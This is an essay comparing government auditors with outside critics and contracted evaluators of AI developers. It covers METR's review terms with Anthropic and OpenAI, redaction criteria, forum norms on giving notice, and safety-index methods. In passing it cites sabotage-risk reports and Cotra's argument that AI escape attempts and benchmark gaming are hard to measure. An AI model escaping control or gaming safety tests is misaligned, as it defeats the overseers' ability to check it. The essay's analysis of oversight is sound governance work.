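Auditors can safely show a draft to a powerful organisation mainly because they have legal access to records, a mandate to publish, independent funding and a follow-up procedure. Critics of AI developers don't have all of these protections, though some have more than others.

Access to records makes the biggest difference. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the agency records GAO needs for its work. According to GAO, these include internal memos, drafts, privileged documents and confidential business data. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General sends a written request to the agency's head, who has 20 days to answer. If the agency still does not produce it, the Comptroller General reports the problem to the President, Congress and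 others, and may sue after another 20 days. The President or the White House budget director can block a lawsuit only on narrow grounds. GAO does not have to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see material it is legally entitled to.

Agencies also have practical reasons not to stall. The Yellow Book requires auditors to report significant constraints on their work, including refusals and excessive delays, and GAO warns that an agency's slowness can shorten the time it has to comment.

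Watchdog groups and independent researchers cannot make a developer hand over its test logs. When OpenAI answered that its tests had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have demanded the results and any internal messages about whether the tests were good enough, while a critic could only ask for them. A contracted evaluator may see such records, but only because the developer agreed, and the developer may refuse next time.

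A critic can still follow the auditor's rule of changing a finding only when the evidence supports the change. This will sometimes be unfair to a developer whose explanation is true but relies on confidential evidence. In that case the critic can print the explanation, say that nobody outside the company has checked it, and express less confidence in the finding if the explanation is plausible.

The second protection is the duty to publish. Under the Yellow Book, auditors should make their reports public unless the terms of the audit, a law or a regulation limits distribution. In some circumstances they must also report fraud or breaches of the law to outside bodies, for example when management has failed to deal with a serious case involving government money. They must do so even if they have resigned or the audited body has dismissed them.

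An auditor can truthfully tell a company's lawyer that dropping the report isn't an option. Outside critics, such as bloggers, are free to publish but have no duty to, so the lawyer knows they could drop their criticism. Critics can partly make up for this by announcing the publication date in their first message and by following a written policy on replies that they posted before the dispute began. A contracted evaluator may have less freedom than a blogger, since its contract may let the developer veto publication.

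Some critics are fairly well protected against financial retaliation. Congress funds GAO, so the agencies GAO audits cannot cut its budget to punish it for a bad report. Inspectors general are more exposed because they work inside the agencies they audit. The U.S. Code requires their regular reports to describe attempts to interfere with their independence, including "budget constraints designed to limit the capabilities of the Office". A watchdog group that takes no money from AI companies may be less exposed to financial pressure from those it criticizes than an inspector general is, although its donors may have their own interests.

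Contracted evaluators are in a weaker position if the developer pays them or can choose a friendlier competitor. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and audit work. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures would give readers less reason to suspect that an evaluator had accepted a developer's comments on a draft just to keep a client.

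Finally, auditors check whether the audited organization did what it promised. After GAO makes recommendations to an agency, the agency has 180 days to tell Congress and GAO in writing what it has done or plans to do. GAO keeps a public database of open recommendations, asks for documents showing that the agency has acted, and verifies them. It closes a recommendation only when the agency has carried it out or done something equivalent, or when circumstances have changed so much that the recommendation no longer matters. Under the Yellow Book, auditors planning a new audit should also ask about relevant earlier findings.

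Agencies have set up their own procedures for meeting these duties. The manual of the US tax agency, the IRS, requires the IRS to state whether it agrees with each audit recommendation and, if so, what it will do. The IRS attaches the planned steps to its response and enters them in a tracking system.

An agency must make a decision that others can examine, but it doesn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. Under the inspector general law, a case counts as closed even if management decides that no action is necessary.

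AI developers have no such obligation to outside critics. A critic can keep a dated list of a company's promises and compare it with the next system card, but can rarely check changes inside the company. SB 53 may help a little, because a developer's reply that a safeguard is already in place is a safety claim, which the law may cover, though a vague promise to do better would be much harder to enforce.

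### Asking for a commitment as well as a reply

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how asking an auditor's second question could help a critic. A reporter who asked only whether OpenAI had broken its safety policy would probably have ended up with two incompatible readings of the policy.

An auditor would also have recommended that OpenAI rewrite the sentence to make clear whether a high cybersecurity rating alone triggers the extra safeguards. OpenAI could have accepted the recommendation while denying any violation, since it had already called the wording "ambiguous". The auditor would then have asked when OpenAI would make the change and checked the next version of the policy. Even if nobody settled the accusation, OpenAI would have had a clearer rule to follow when it released its next model.

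Recommendations don't suit every critic. A reporter who advises a company on its safety policy becomes a participant in the story and may be reluctant to criticise the result. A critic may also know that a safeguard failed without knowing how to repair it. The Yellow Book calls for recommendations only when they are feasible and the findings support them, and says they should be specific and addressed to somebody with the authority to act. A critic following this standard would write "publish the conditions of the autonomy test by March" rather than "improve transparency".

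The full audit timetable is also too slow for much criticism of AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so after a 30-day comment period a critic might publish about a model the company has already changed. GAO has a quicker procedure for testimony to Congress based on new or ongoing work. Its staff discuss the facts and their implications with the audited agency in a meeting or phone call, consider the agency's views while preparing the testimony, and say in the testimony if the agency could not find time for the discussion. A critic with a few days could do the same with a developer and still ask what it plans to change.

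## What outside evaluators with inside access let developers review

Unlike government auditors, who have a legal right to see internal records, contracted evaluators of AI companies see them only if the company agrees. In return, the company usually asks to review what the evaluators publish. METR describes these terms in its reports, which show how they changed between August 2025 and November 2026.

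### What each side gets

Inside access can give an evaluator a lot of material. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, carried very little risk of sabotage that would contribute to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, a draft critique by one of its own teams, sample data from its tests, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not passed one of its capability thresholds.

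METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, such as that the company knew of nothing else researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers, so it published the questions. When METR asked for more detail on one answer, Anthropic investigated, found that the answer might have been wrong, and revised parts of its report.

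METR also tested the answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had done only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but a reporter who gets a statement from a press office usually can't interview even one employee this way.

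In return, the evaluator keeps the developer's information confidential. METR (2026) explained in a February post that it sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by codename.

These precautions can make an evaluator's own work harder to check. GAO suggests that an experienced auditor from outside the audit compare a draft with the evidence, but an evaluator who is allowed to tell only a few colleagues has fewer people to ask. In 2025 Anthropic at first shared its report with a small team at METR, and the team could later bring in the rest of METR's core staff. METR also had permission to talk to another evaluator, Apollo Research, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4, whereas reporters would not expect to need a company's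 permission to compare notes about it.

Anthropic also reviewed the text of METR's October 2025 document before publication because of their nondisclosure agreement. METR thought this reasonable, given what it had seen. The two organisations informally understood that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information, not approve conclusions about safety. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the document as it stood. METR wrote that the review had not altered its conclusions or tone.

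If the people who reached the informal understanding left, or if the two organisations fell out, METR would have only the written agreement to rely on. An evaluator would do better to state the purpose of the review in the contract.

METR runs mostly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones, so developers have little financial leverage over it. However, METR uses a significant amount of free access to their models, and a developer that disliked a review could end that access or decline to share its records next time.

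### METR's terms from August 2025 to November 2026

The table compares five engagements in order of publication. The first was with OpenAI and the others were with Anthropic.

| Engagement | Draft shown | Redaction right | Veto | Disclosure of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | Yes, to communications and legal staff | Yes, through the approval requirement | Yes; OpenAI had to approve the report | A METR researcher later listed what was missing |
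| Review of the pilot risk report, October 2025 | Yes | Anthropic checked for confidential information and changed nothing | None over conclusions, by informal understanding | METR also judged Anthropic's redactions to the risk report itself |
| Review of the section on automated research, May 2026 | Yes | Yes, through the veto | Yes, unused | METR published two versions and explained the differences |
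| Review of the section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Yes, over any part; unused | Yes, unused | METR stated that there were none |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Yes | Yes, over non-public information; used heavily | No | METR could disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

OpenAI had unusually broad control over the GPT-5 report because both its lawyers and its communications staff had to approve it. Lawyers may check only for breaches of the nondisclosure agreement, but communications staff are employed to protect the company's reputation, so readers have more reason to wonder what changes they asked for.

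Lucas Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, partly answered that question in a LessWrong comment. He wrote that METR had removed details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August, and that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers still had to take his word for it, but they learned more from his list than they would have from a bare statement that some material was missing.

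### Four criteria for judging a redaction

In August 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions that it planned to make in its own risk report. METR used four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the evaluator agrees with the company's public reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
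- **Materiality:** whether the missing text matters to any of the evaluator's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed between generations. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR could assure the public that nothing was missing elsewhere. METR accepted Anthropic's reasons, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. It also found the balance reasonable, because publishing the details would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm.

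The most useful result came from METR's assessment of whether missing information was material. METR thought the missing information about differences between models was important for judging what Opus 4 could do and whether the report's argument also applied to Opus 4.1, so it recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final report then disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4, and it gave some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. METR agreed that the estimate itself should stay private. Readers could now see which part of the argument depended on hidden evidence, and that an outsider had looked at that evidence.

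METR (2026) used the same criteria in March 2026 to review another Anthropic risk report, on Opus 4.6. But the criteria apply only to text that a company has written and then removed, so they don't help when a company leaves evidence out of the report from the start.

Two months later, METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude the underlying material. A report without redactions can therefore leave out more than a redacted one, so an evaluator should ask for the right to comment on omissions as well as redactions.

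### Vetoes that Anthropic did not use

The May 2026 review was critical, and Anthropic could have stopped it. METR agreed that the models carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. However, it found that the company's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because of problems with the staff survey, so it relied on other evidence. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting this through. But an unused veto may still affect what reviewers write, since they know that the company can reject the result, and readers can't tell whether a cautious reviewer left anything out.

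METR was unusually open about how it handled Anthropic's response. It expected Anthropic to update the risk report, so it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes. It recommended that readers use the original and described the differences in appendices. GAO must disclose significant changes that result from an agency's comments, but its readers don't normally get the earlier draft to compare.

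Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March. METR circulated a courtesy draft a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval. This was much closer to the notice a journalist gives than to OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report nine months earlier. METR also stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

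On 14 October 2026, METR published a general statement of its approach to risk assessment. The statement included the right to disclose redactions, a right METR relied on in November. Anthropic announced its new access arrangement on 15 October, but the review METR published on 20 October was still subject to a full veto. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that they had begun the work before the announcement and did not have the new access. They expected different terms in future.

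The terms therefore did not loosen steadily. Anthropic had less formal control over the October 2025 review than over those of May and 20 October 2026, and METR staff were apparently examining two sections of the same August risk report under different terms. To know how free an evaluator was, a reader needs the terms of that particular engagement, because the publication date and the developer's latest announcement are not enough to establish it.

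### Anthropic's October terms

Anthropic said on 15 October that it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution was to let evaluators see this information and have them "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. It hoped to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

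In September, Anthropic had also promised stronger outside assessment, and it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, and kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company had no veto over the publication of METR's risk analyses.

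Giving up the veto was a real concession, since a veto lets a company suppress a conclusion merely because it is embarrassing. If the company can only redact, it has to identify particular information as confidential, and the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing.

Anthropic also said that evaluators should have expertise in assessing the most capable models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. It said they should be independent, meaning they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition better than the operational one, since its team now works at Anthropic on Anthropic's equipment. Deep access probably makes some operational dependence unavoidable. Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement raised questions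 about independent oversight and transparency.

The same standard may be harder for some of Anthropic's other evaluators to meet. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy that announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture may do careful work, but it makes money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models, so it has a reason to want them to look safe. It should disclose that interest at the top of its reports.

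### The November redactions

METR's assessment of 5 November was the first major test of the new arrangement. Brinsa reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR saw test results for unreleased Anthropic models and internal measurements from training, and could ask the company's researchers to explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

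Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

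This reason is more convincing here than it would be for most safety claims. METR was studying how much AI speeds up AI research, so a detailed account of what had worked at Anthropic could help a competitor copy it. If several companies did, the risk that METR was assessing would probably grow. Unfortunately, the same reason applies to much of the best evidence on the question, because the case for hiding a document gets stronger the more precisely it explains why research has sped up.

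Anthropic also decides for itself which information qualifies. In October 2025, METR told readers that the company's redactions struck a reasonable balance. In November 2026, according to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it. Readers might take this as mild disapproval, but they can't be sure. METR could have given them a clear answer by saying whether these redactions also struck a reasonable balance.

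The right to disclose redactions worked. METR opened its assessment with a summary of what had happened, and later included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. In the companion review of Anthropic's risk report, METR described every redaction important to its conclusions. METR could not have been so explicit in either document if Anthropic had been able to keep the redactions themselves secret.

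The redactions also did not stop METR from publishing its view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, it would probably have removed this conclusion, although it may have had no right to do so.

### What the public loses

METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". This applies to the figures that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or three times the earlier one.

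The main published calculation used Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark score and gave an increase of about 1.9 times. Its confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would hardly matter, to 2.9, which would be alarming. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It settled on a figure near two by relying partly on evidence it couldn't publish.

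This is harder for readers to accept because the hidden evidence did not all support the same conclusion. Much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain, and the METR team was not unanimous. A statistician independent of both organisations might have sided with the minority or noticed something everyone had missed, but never had the chance to examine the evidence.

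News reports can leave out the uncertainty entirely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) stated in its summary line that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to an independent monitoring group. Someone who read only that line would not know that most of the best evidence was secret, or that the group's members disagreed.

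Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the general argument six weeks earlier. She wrote that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether models do well on safety benchmarks only because their developer taught them to. She concluded that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment.

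Her argument shows a difference between AI evaluation and GAO's audits. An auditor who checks whether an agency followed its own policy can withhold some records without much loss, because readers know roughly what checking a policy involves. An evaluator of AI risk is often inventing the method while applying it, so other researchers need the evidence, including the test data, to repeat the tests and find out whether the method works. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made a related point about the October arrangement, arguing that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

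Cotra's argument does not show that companies should publish everything, because a developer would probably share much less with METR if it expected all of it to become public. A contract could instead set a date on which each redaction expires, since training details lose much of their value to competitors as newer models replace older ones. A second evaluator, under the same duty of secrecy, could also examine the hidden evidence and say whether it agreed with METR's reading.

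### Other evaluators and proposed standards

Some evaluators' findings are published in the developer's own documents. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing that version, and Anthropic included the advice in the model's system card in May 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has a section on METR's evaluation. Sato agreed with a reader that METR's own report should have specified which version of GPT-5 it tested, and noted that the system card was clearer on this.

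A finding in a system card reaches people as they read the developer's safety claims. But the developer chooses how much space the finding gets and what surrounds it, so an evaluator should also keep the right to publish a full account separately. Government evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, may have more reasons to withhold results, because some of what they test bears on national security.

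In November 2026, OpenAI adopted a version of embedded evaluation, signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and thought the agreements plausibly fulfilled OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. But he argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic by giving evaluators employee-level access. Access also affects what evaluators can publish, because a developer that limits it from the start has less need to redact their findings later.

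*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes more demanding rules, under which evaluators would work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. METR's reviews of Anthropic have been somewhat less frequent, with gaps of about five months before the March and October 2026 reviews. A fixed schedule would make it harder for a developer to delay an awkward report by arguing over its wording, because readers would notice that it was late.

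GovAI also recommends clear escalation mechanisms, so that evaluators know in advance whom to tell about a serious problem. If the evidence redacted in November had revealed an immediate danger, METR could have published its conclusion and said that evidence was missing, but a government official deciding whether to act would have wanted to see that evidence. Government auditors sometimes have a duty to report serious wrongdoing to outside bodies, but a contracted evaluator bound by a nondisclosure agreement can do so only if the agreement includes an exception.

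Brundage and colleagues propose redacted public reports and full private ones, which would help here, particularly if a regulator received the full version. They also want standard contract terms. With those terms, readers of METR's reviews would not have had to check each one to learn whether the developer could have blocked it.

GovAI and Brundage et al. mainly discuss evaluators who have a contract. Journalists and watchdog groups that work from public documents have no confidential material to protect and have promised the developer nothing, so they have no reason to give the developer a veto or a redaction right in exchange for a comment.

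## Whether critics without inside access contact developers first

Critics who have no editor and no contract with a developer decide for themselves whether to contact it before publishing. Many publish on LessWrong or on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good they can. Users of both sites have argued since at least 2023 about whether critics should show their posts to the organisations they criticise. Most were discussing charities, but much of what they said also applies to AI companies.

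### A week's notice and its opponents

Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Run Posts By Orgs*, asked critics to let an organisation review a draft before they published it, unless the matter was very urgent. He argued that outsiders often lack important details. He also wrote that an organisation's staff, if given no warning, can either drop their other work, perhaps over a weekend, to answer at once, or answer later, when many readers have seen the criticism and most of them will never see the reply.

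Kaufman thought a week was usually enough. A critic might wait a little longer if a key person was away, but could refuse if the organisation kept trying to move the date. The organisation would see more than a journalist would normally show it, but the critic had no duty to change the draft or discuss it in private.

His example of good practice was a critique of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity research group, over its estimate of how much therapy helps the rest of a patient's household. The critic sent it to the institute in advance, and the institute published a detailed reply at the same time as the critique. In the discussion that followed, supporters of the practice cited a forum post published without notice, in which a user asked why Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gave $1.6 million to a consultancy. Some readers thought the post was exposing corruption, and Founders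 Pledge rushed to reply. The user agreed that the suspicion would have been wrong. Another reader saw no accusation in the post, which suggests that critics can't always tell how damaging their own writing will look.

Staff at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, disagreed with Kaufman. They worried that people who felt deceived or mistreated by a former employer might stay silent if they first had to tell that employer what they planned to publish. They also thought some of these people would be afraid to admit their fear. One Lightcone employee guessed that a duty to contact organisations first would have raised by about 40% the chance that two valuable critical posts appeared a year late or never.

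The same employee also argued that a lack of criticism is some evidence that an organisation behaves well if people can criticise it easily, but very little evidence if they can't. An organisation that wants people to trust it for good reasons should therefore want criticism to be easy, and the employee said that nobody needed to check with Lightcone before criticising it.

Kaufman added an exception for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation. He had already accepted that the practice would prevent a few good posts, because some people write in one sitting and lose motivation if they have to wait a week. After that, the two sides mainly disagreed about how many posts would be lost, which can't be measured because those posts were never written. One problem with the exception is that a critic who uses it tells readers the organisation is frightening.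 Another is that critics who would simply have lost interest can't say so without looking lazy.

In *Arguing without warning*, the blogger dynomight opposed any duty to give notice, even between friends. Dynomight thinks careful criticism is already too rare because checking other people's work earns little glory. Dynomight once wrote several times to an education study's authors to ask for figures missing from their paper. They never answered, even after two better-known writers took up the matter. A rule that assumes the people being criticized will help will often waste the critic's time.

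According to dynomight, private conversations can also leave the public worse informed. If a critic drops a doubt after the subject of the criticism answers it by email, other readers with the same doubt never see the answer, and readers who would have found the answer weak never hear of the doubt. But a critic can publish the exchange, even when the doubt turned out to be mistaken.

The same essay argues that critics should judge what somebody wrote, since readers see only the text and not the writer's intentions. This works well for some criticism of safety claims. A critic who says that a system card gives too little evidence for a conclusion needs only the system card, and the criticism holds even if the developer has better evidence that it has not published. But a critic who says that a developer released a model without a required safeguard is making a claim about what happened inside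 the company. The developer's records could show that this claim is false, however carefully the critic read the public documents.

### What the forum asks of critics and organisations

The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators encourage critics to make contact in almost all cases, and to allow enough time for a reply to appear alongside the post. They do not ban people or remove posts for ignoring this advice, and they changed the word "norm" to "practice" to make clear that it is not a rule. Earlier forum guidance suggests allowing a week or two, and includes template emails in which the critic states the publication date and whether the draft is still open to changes.

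The moderators also offer to contact the organisation on a critic's behalf, or to collect its comments and publish them with the critique. This helps a critic who finds direct contact stressful, though someone afraid of being identified would still have to trust the moderators.

A forum member then put the question to a vote in *Poll*. It covered criticism that could materially damage a reputation if people read it without a response. Meaningful notice meant enough time for a reasonable reply, though not necessarily as much as the organisation wanted. Most voters who explained themselves leaned towards giving notice, and those who named a period suggested two or three weeks, longer than the roughly one week intended as the midpoint of the scale. One voter started 20% towards "seen as optional" but moved to 80% towards "almost always done" after reading the definition properly. Two others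 opposed the idea because even small inconveniences put people off writing. Voters chose whether to explain themselves, so the explanations are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each view is.

The poll left out posts responding to something the organisation had recently published, because its author saw them as continuing a conversation the organisation began. It therefore would not cover a critique of a new system card, or much other criticism of AI safety claims. This exclusion seems right for a critic who disputes the card's reasoning, but wrong for one who uses the card to accuse the company of breaking the law, because publishing the card did not give the company a chance to answer that accusation.

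The poll's author also wanted a fairly clear standard for how much notice is enough, so that critics could show they had met it. Without one, readers may argue about the critic's manners instead of the criticism, as they did in the long dispute over a 2023 post about the organisation Nonlinear.

Another forum member complained that these plans benefited organisations but made extra work for critics. In this member's experience, organisations replied quickly to polished public posts but were slow and unreliable when someone just asked a question. A critic could spend dozens of hours on a draft and only then learn that the concern had a simple answer. The member wanted organisations to promise publicly to answer early questions within a set time, and to repeat the promise whenever they asked for advance notice.

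Supporters of giving developers notice replied that it also helps critics, because a post with fewer mistakes is more persuasive. One commenter had published a revised version of a model by the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy without showing it to anyone there first. Readers immediately found a coding error that changed the conclusions dramatically. A private check might have saved some embarrassment, although the public comments also caught the error.

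A more serious objection is that a question written in seconds may take days to answer well. A finished draft at least shows that the critic cares about the answer. Idle questions could overwhelm a small charity, but a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic could afford to have someone answer factual questions about its system cards. It could limit the service to published safety claims, promise a reply within a week, and post the answers publicly. Critics would then have much less reason to complain that only the company benefits from advance notice.

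Critics should still be careful about what they send. The same member described an organisation that promised confidentiality and then forwarded a draft to the person its author wanted to keep it from. The member believed this was an honest mistake. A large company has more people who can make the same mistake, so a critic with a vulnerable source should send questions that would do no harm if they reached the wrong person.

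### Whether OpenAI deserves the same notice as a small charity

Some forum users think the practice was never meant for companies like OpenAI. One said that a charity with few staff and little money deserves a chance to prepare because a post could hurt it, whereas a rich and famous organisation already faces plenty of debate. Under the forum's earlier guidance, someone arguing that McDonald's shouldn't serve meat need not write to the company first. *Poll* also exempts Anthropic, arguing that a multi-billion-dollar company was not part of the movement and that its executives were never going to come to the forum to defend themselves.

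These users are right that a large company needs less protection. OpenAI is unlikely to lose its funding over a forum post, and it has a press office, lawyers and easy access to newspapers. When the Midas Project accused it of breaking California's SB 53, Fortune published OpenAI's denial the same day it reported the accusation, a response few charities could get.

But large companies often don't use this advantage. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, graded eight AI companies in December 2025, reporters asked the companies to comment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) printed a sentence from Google DeepMind and what seemed to be an automated message from xAI that read "Legacy media lies". The other six companies did not immediately respond. Even when a company answers in a newspaper, people who saw only the original forum post may miss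 the answer, as Kaufman feared readers would miss a charity's late reply.

An AI company also has far more information that its critics lack than a small charity does. A charity's critic may be able to reconstruct a decision from a public grant report. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Nolan that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy. An outsider had no way to know what that group had looked at. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A critic could have written to ask how the advisory group reconciled its judgement with that result. An answer would have been more useful than the general statement of confidence that the company gave the press.

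OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* stated that the company was treating the model as high in cybersecurity capability although it did not "have definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold. A critic who wrote that tests had shown the model to be highly dangerous would have overstated the evidence, and a factual check would probably have caught the error.

Contact would have helped less with the other half of the dispute, which was about the policy's wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find the policy ambiguous. OpenAI's account of what it had meant could not change that wording, and Calvin was entitled to publish his reading without contacting OpenAI first.

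So a company's size mostly weakens the fairness argument for contacting it first and strengthens the accuracy argument. A critic of OpenAI should ask about facts that only OpenAI has, but has little reason to delay publishing so that a press office can polish its reply. Two or three days may be enough for a narrow question. Kaufman's exception for retaliation also applies. OpenAI had subpoenaed The Midas Project the year before the group made its allegation, so the group could reasonably have chosen not to warn the company.

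### What raters and watchdogs do

Groups that regularly criticise AI developers handle contact with them very differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, had the most organised process. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute emailed each company a 35-question survey on 20 April and passed the evidence to seven outside reviewers on 3 June, so the companies had at most 44 days to respond. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered. The institute highlighted their answers for the reviewers and printed them in full in an appendix.

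That is generous by the standards of journalism, but the companies were responding to questions rather than allegations. The survey covered whistleblowing, external testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. It had no heading on military work, yet reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an air strike on a school. Ofcom's rules would normally require a broadcaster to give the company a chance to respond to such a damaging claim. The institute did include a public answer from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that he did not know how the military had used the system but that a human had made the final decision. Channel 4 sometimes accepts a public answer like this in place of a letter.

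The institute's description of its method also doesn't mention showing companies their draft grades. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating, has let developers contest their initial scores. Contesting grades in the safety index would be harder, because the reviewers do not use fixed weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company could correct the evidence about itself but could hardly check how a reviewer used that evidence to decide on a grade. The institute could still send each company its evidence sheet before the reviewers see it.

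Ignoring the survey puts a company at a disadvantage, because answering it is one of the 37 indicators and a company that doesn't answer loses the chance to report good practices that outsiders can't see. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four companies that did not respond. They also received the four lowest scores.

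Not answering may have lowered the companies' scores, or companies that do little about safety may have little to report. Two changes since the previous index fit both explanations. In December 2025, Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not answer, according to Fortune (2025). It answered in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI stopped answering and dropped from fourth to seventh. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, so answering cannot be the only reason it rose.

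Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune that companies had begun to take the index more seriously and that some had improved their practices. He cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy. The survey has more questions about whistleblowing than about any other topic, so repeated questions may have had some effect, though Tegmark has an obvious interest in reporting such progress.

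SaferAI, a French nonprofit, needs less from companies because it rates only their published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria. Two researchers assigned the scores and two others reviewed them. Their account of this process mentions no contact with the companies. They published quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score, so a company can see which sentence lowered its score and dispute the score after publication.

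The researchers ask what a framework commits a company to do, so their method gives credit only for what is in the framework. They mention that Anthropic described a useful kind of safety testing in 2022, and that they could not tell whether the company still did it. Emailing the company might have settled this, but the answer would not have changed the score. The researchers accept that a company with good private practices and sparse documents may score too low under this method.

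SaferAI had much closer contact with one company it rated, G42 of Abu Dhabi, whose framework it helped write. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic on 34% and OpenAI on 33%. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's help, and the published reasoning lets readers check the score for favouritism. But G42 had already received the rater's advice on what a good framework contains, which is worth more than seeing a draft score. A rater that advises one company should offer comparable advice to the others or leave that company out of the ranking.

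AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers a wider range of evidence, including research and system cards. Stelling and colleagues note that the site gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. Because the two raters were measuring different things, Meta would have needed to discuss the wording of its policy with SaferAI and its research and testing with AI Lab Watch if it had contacted both.

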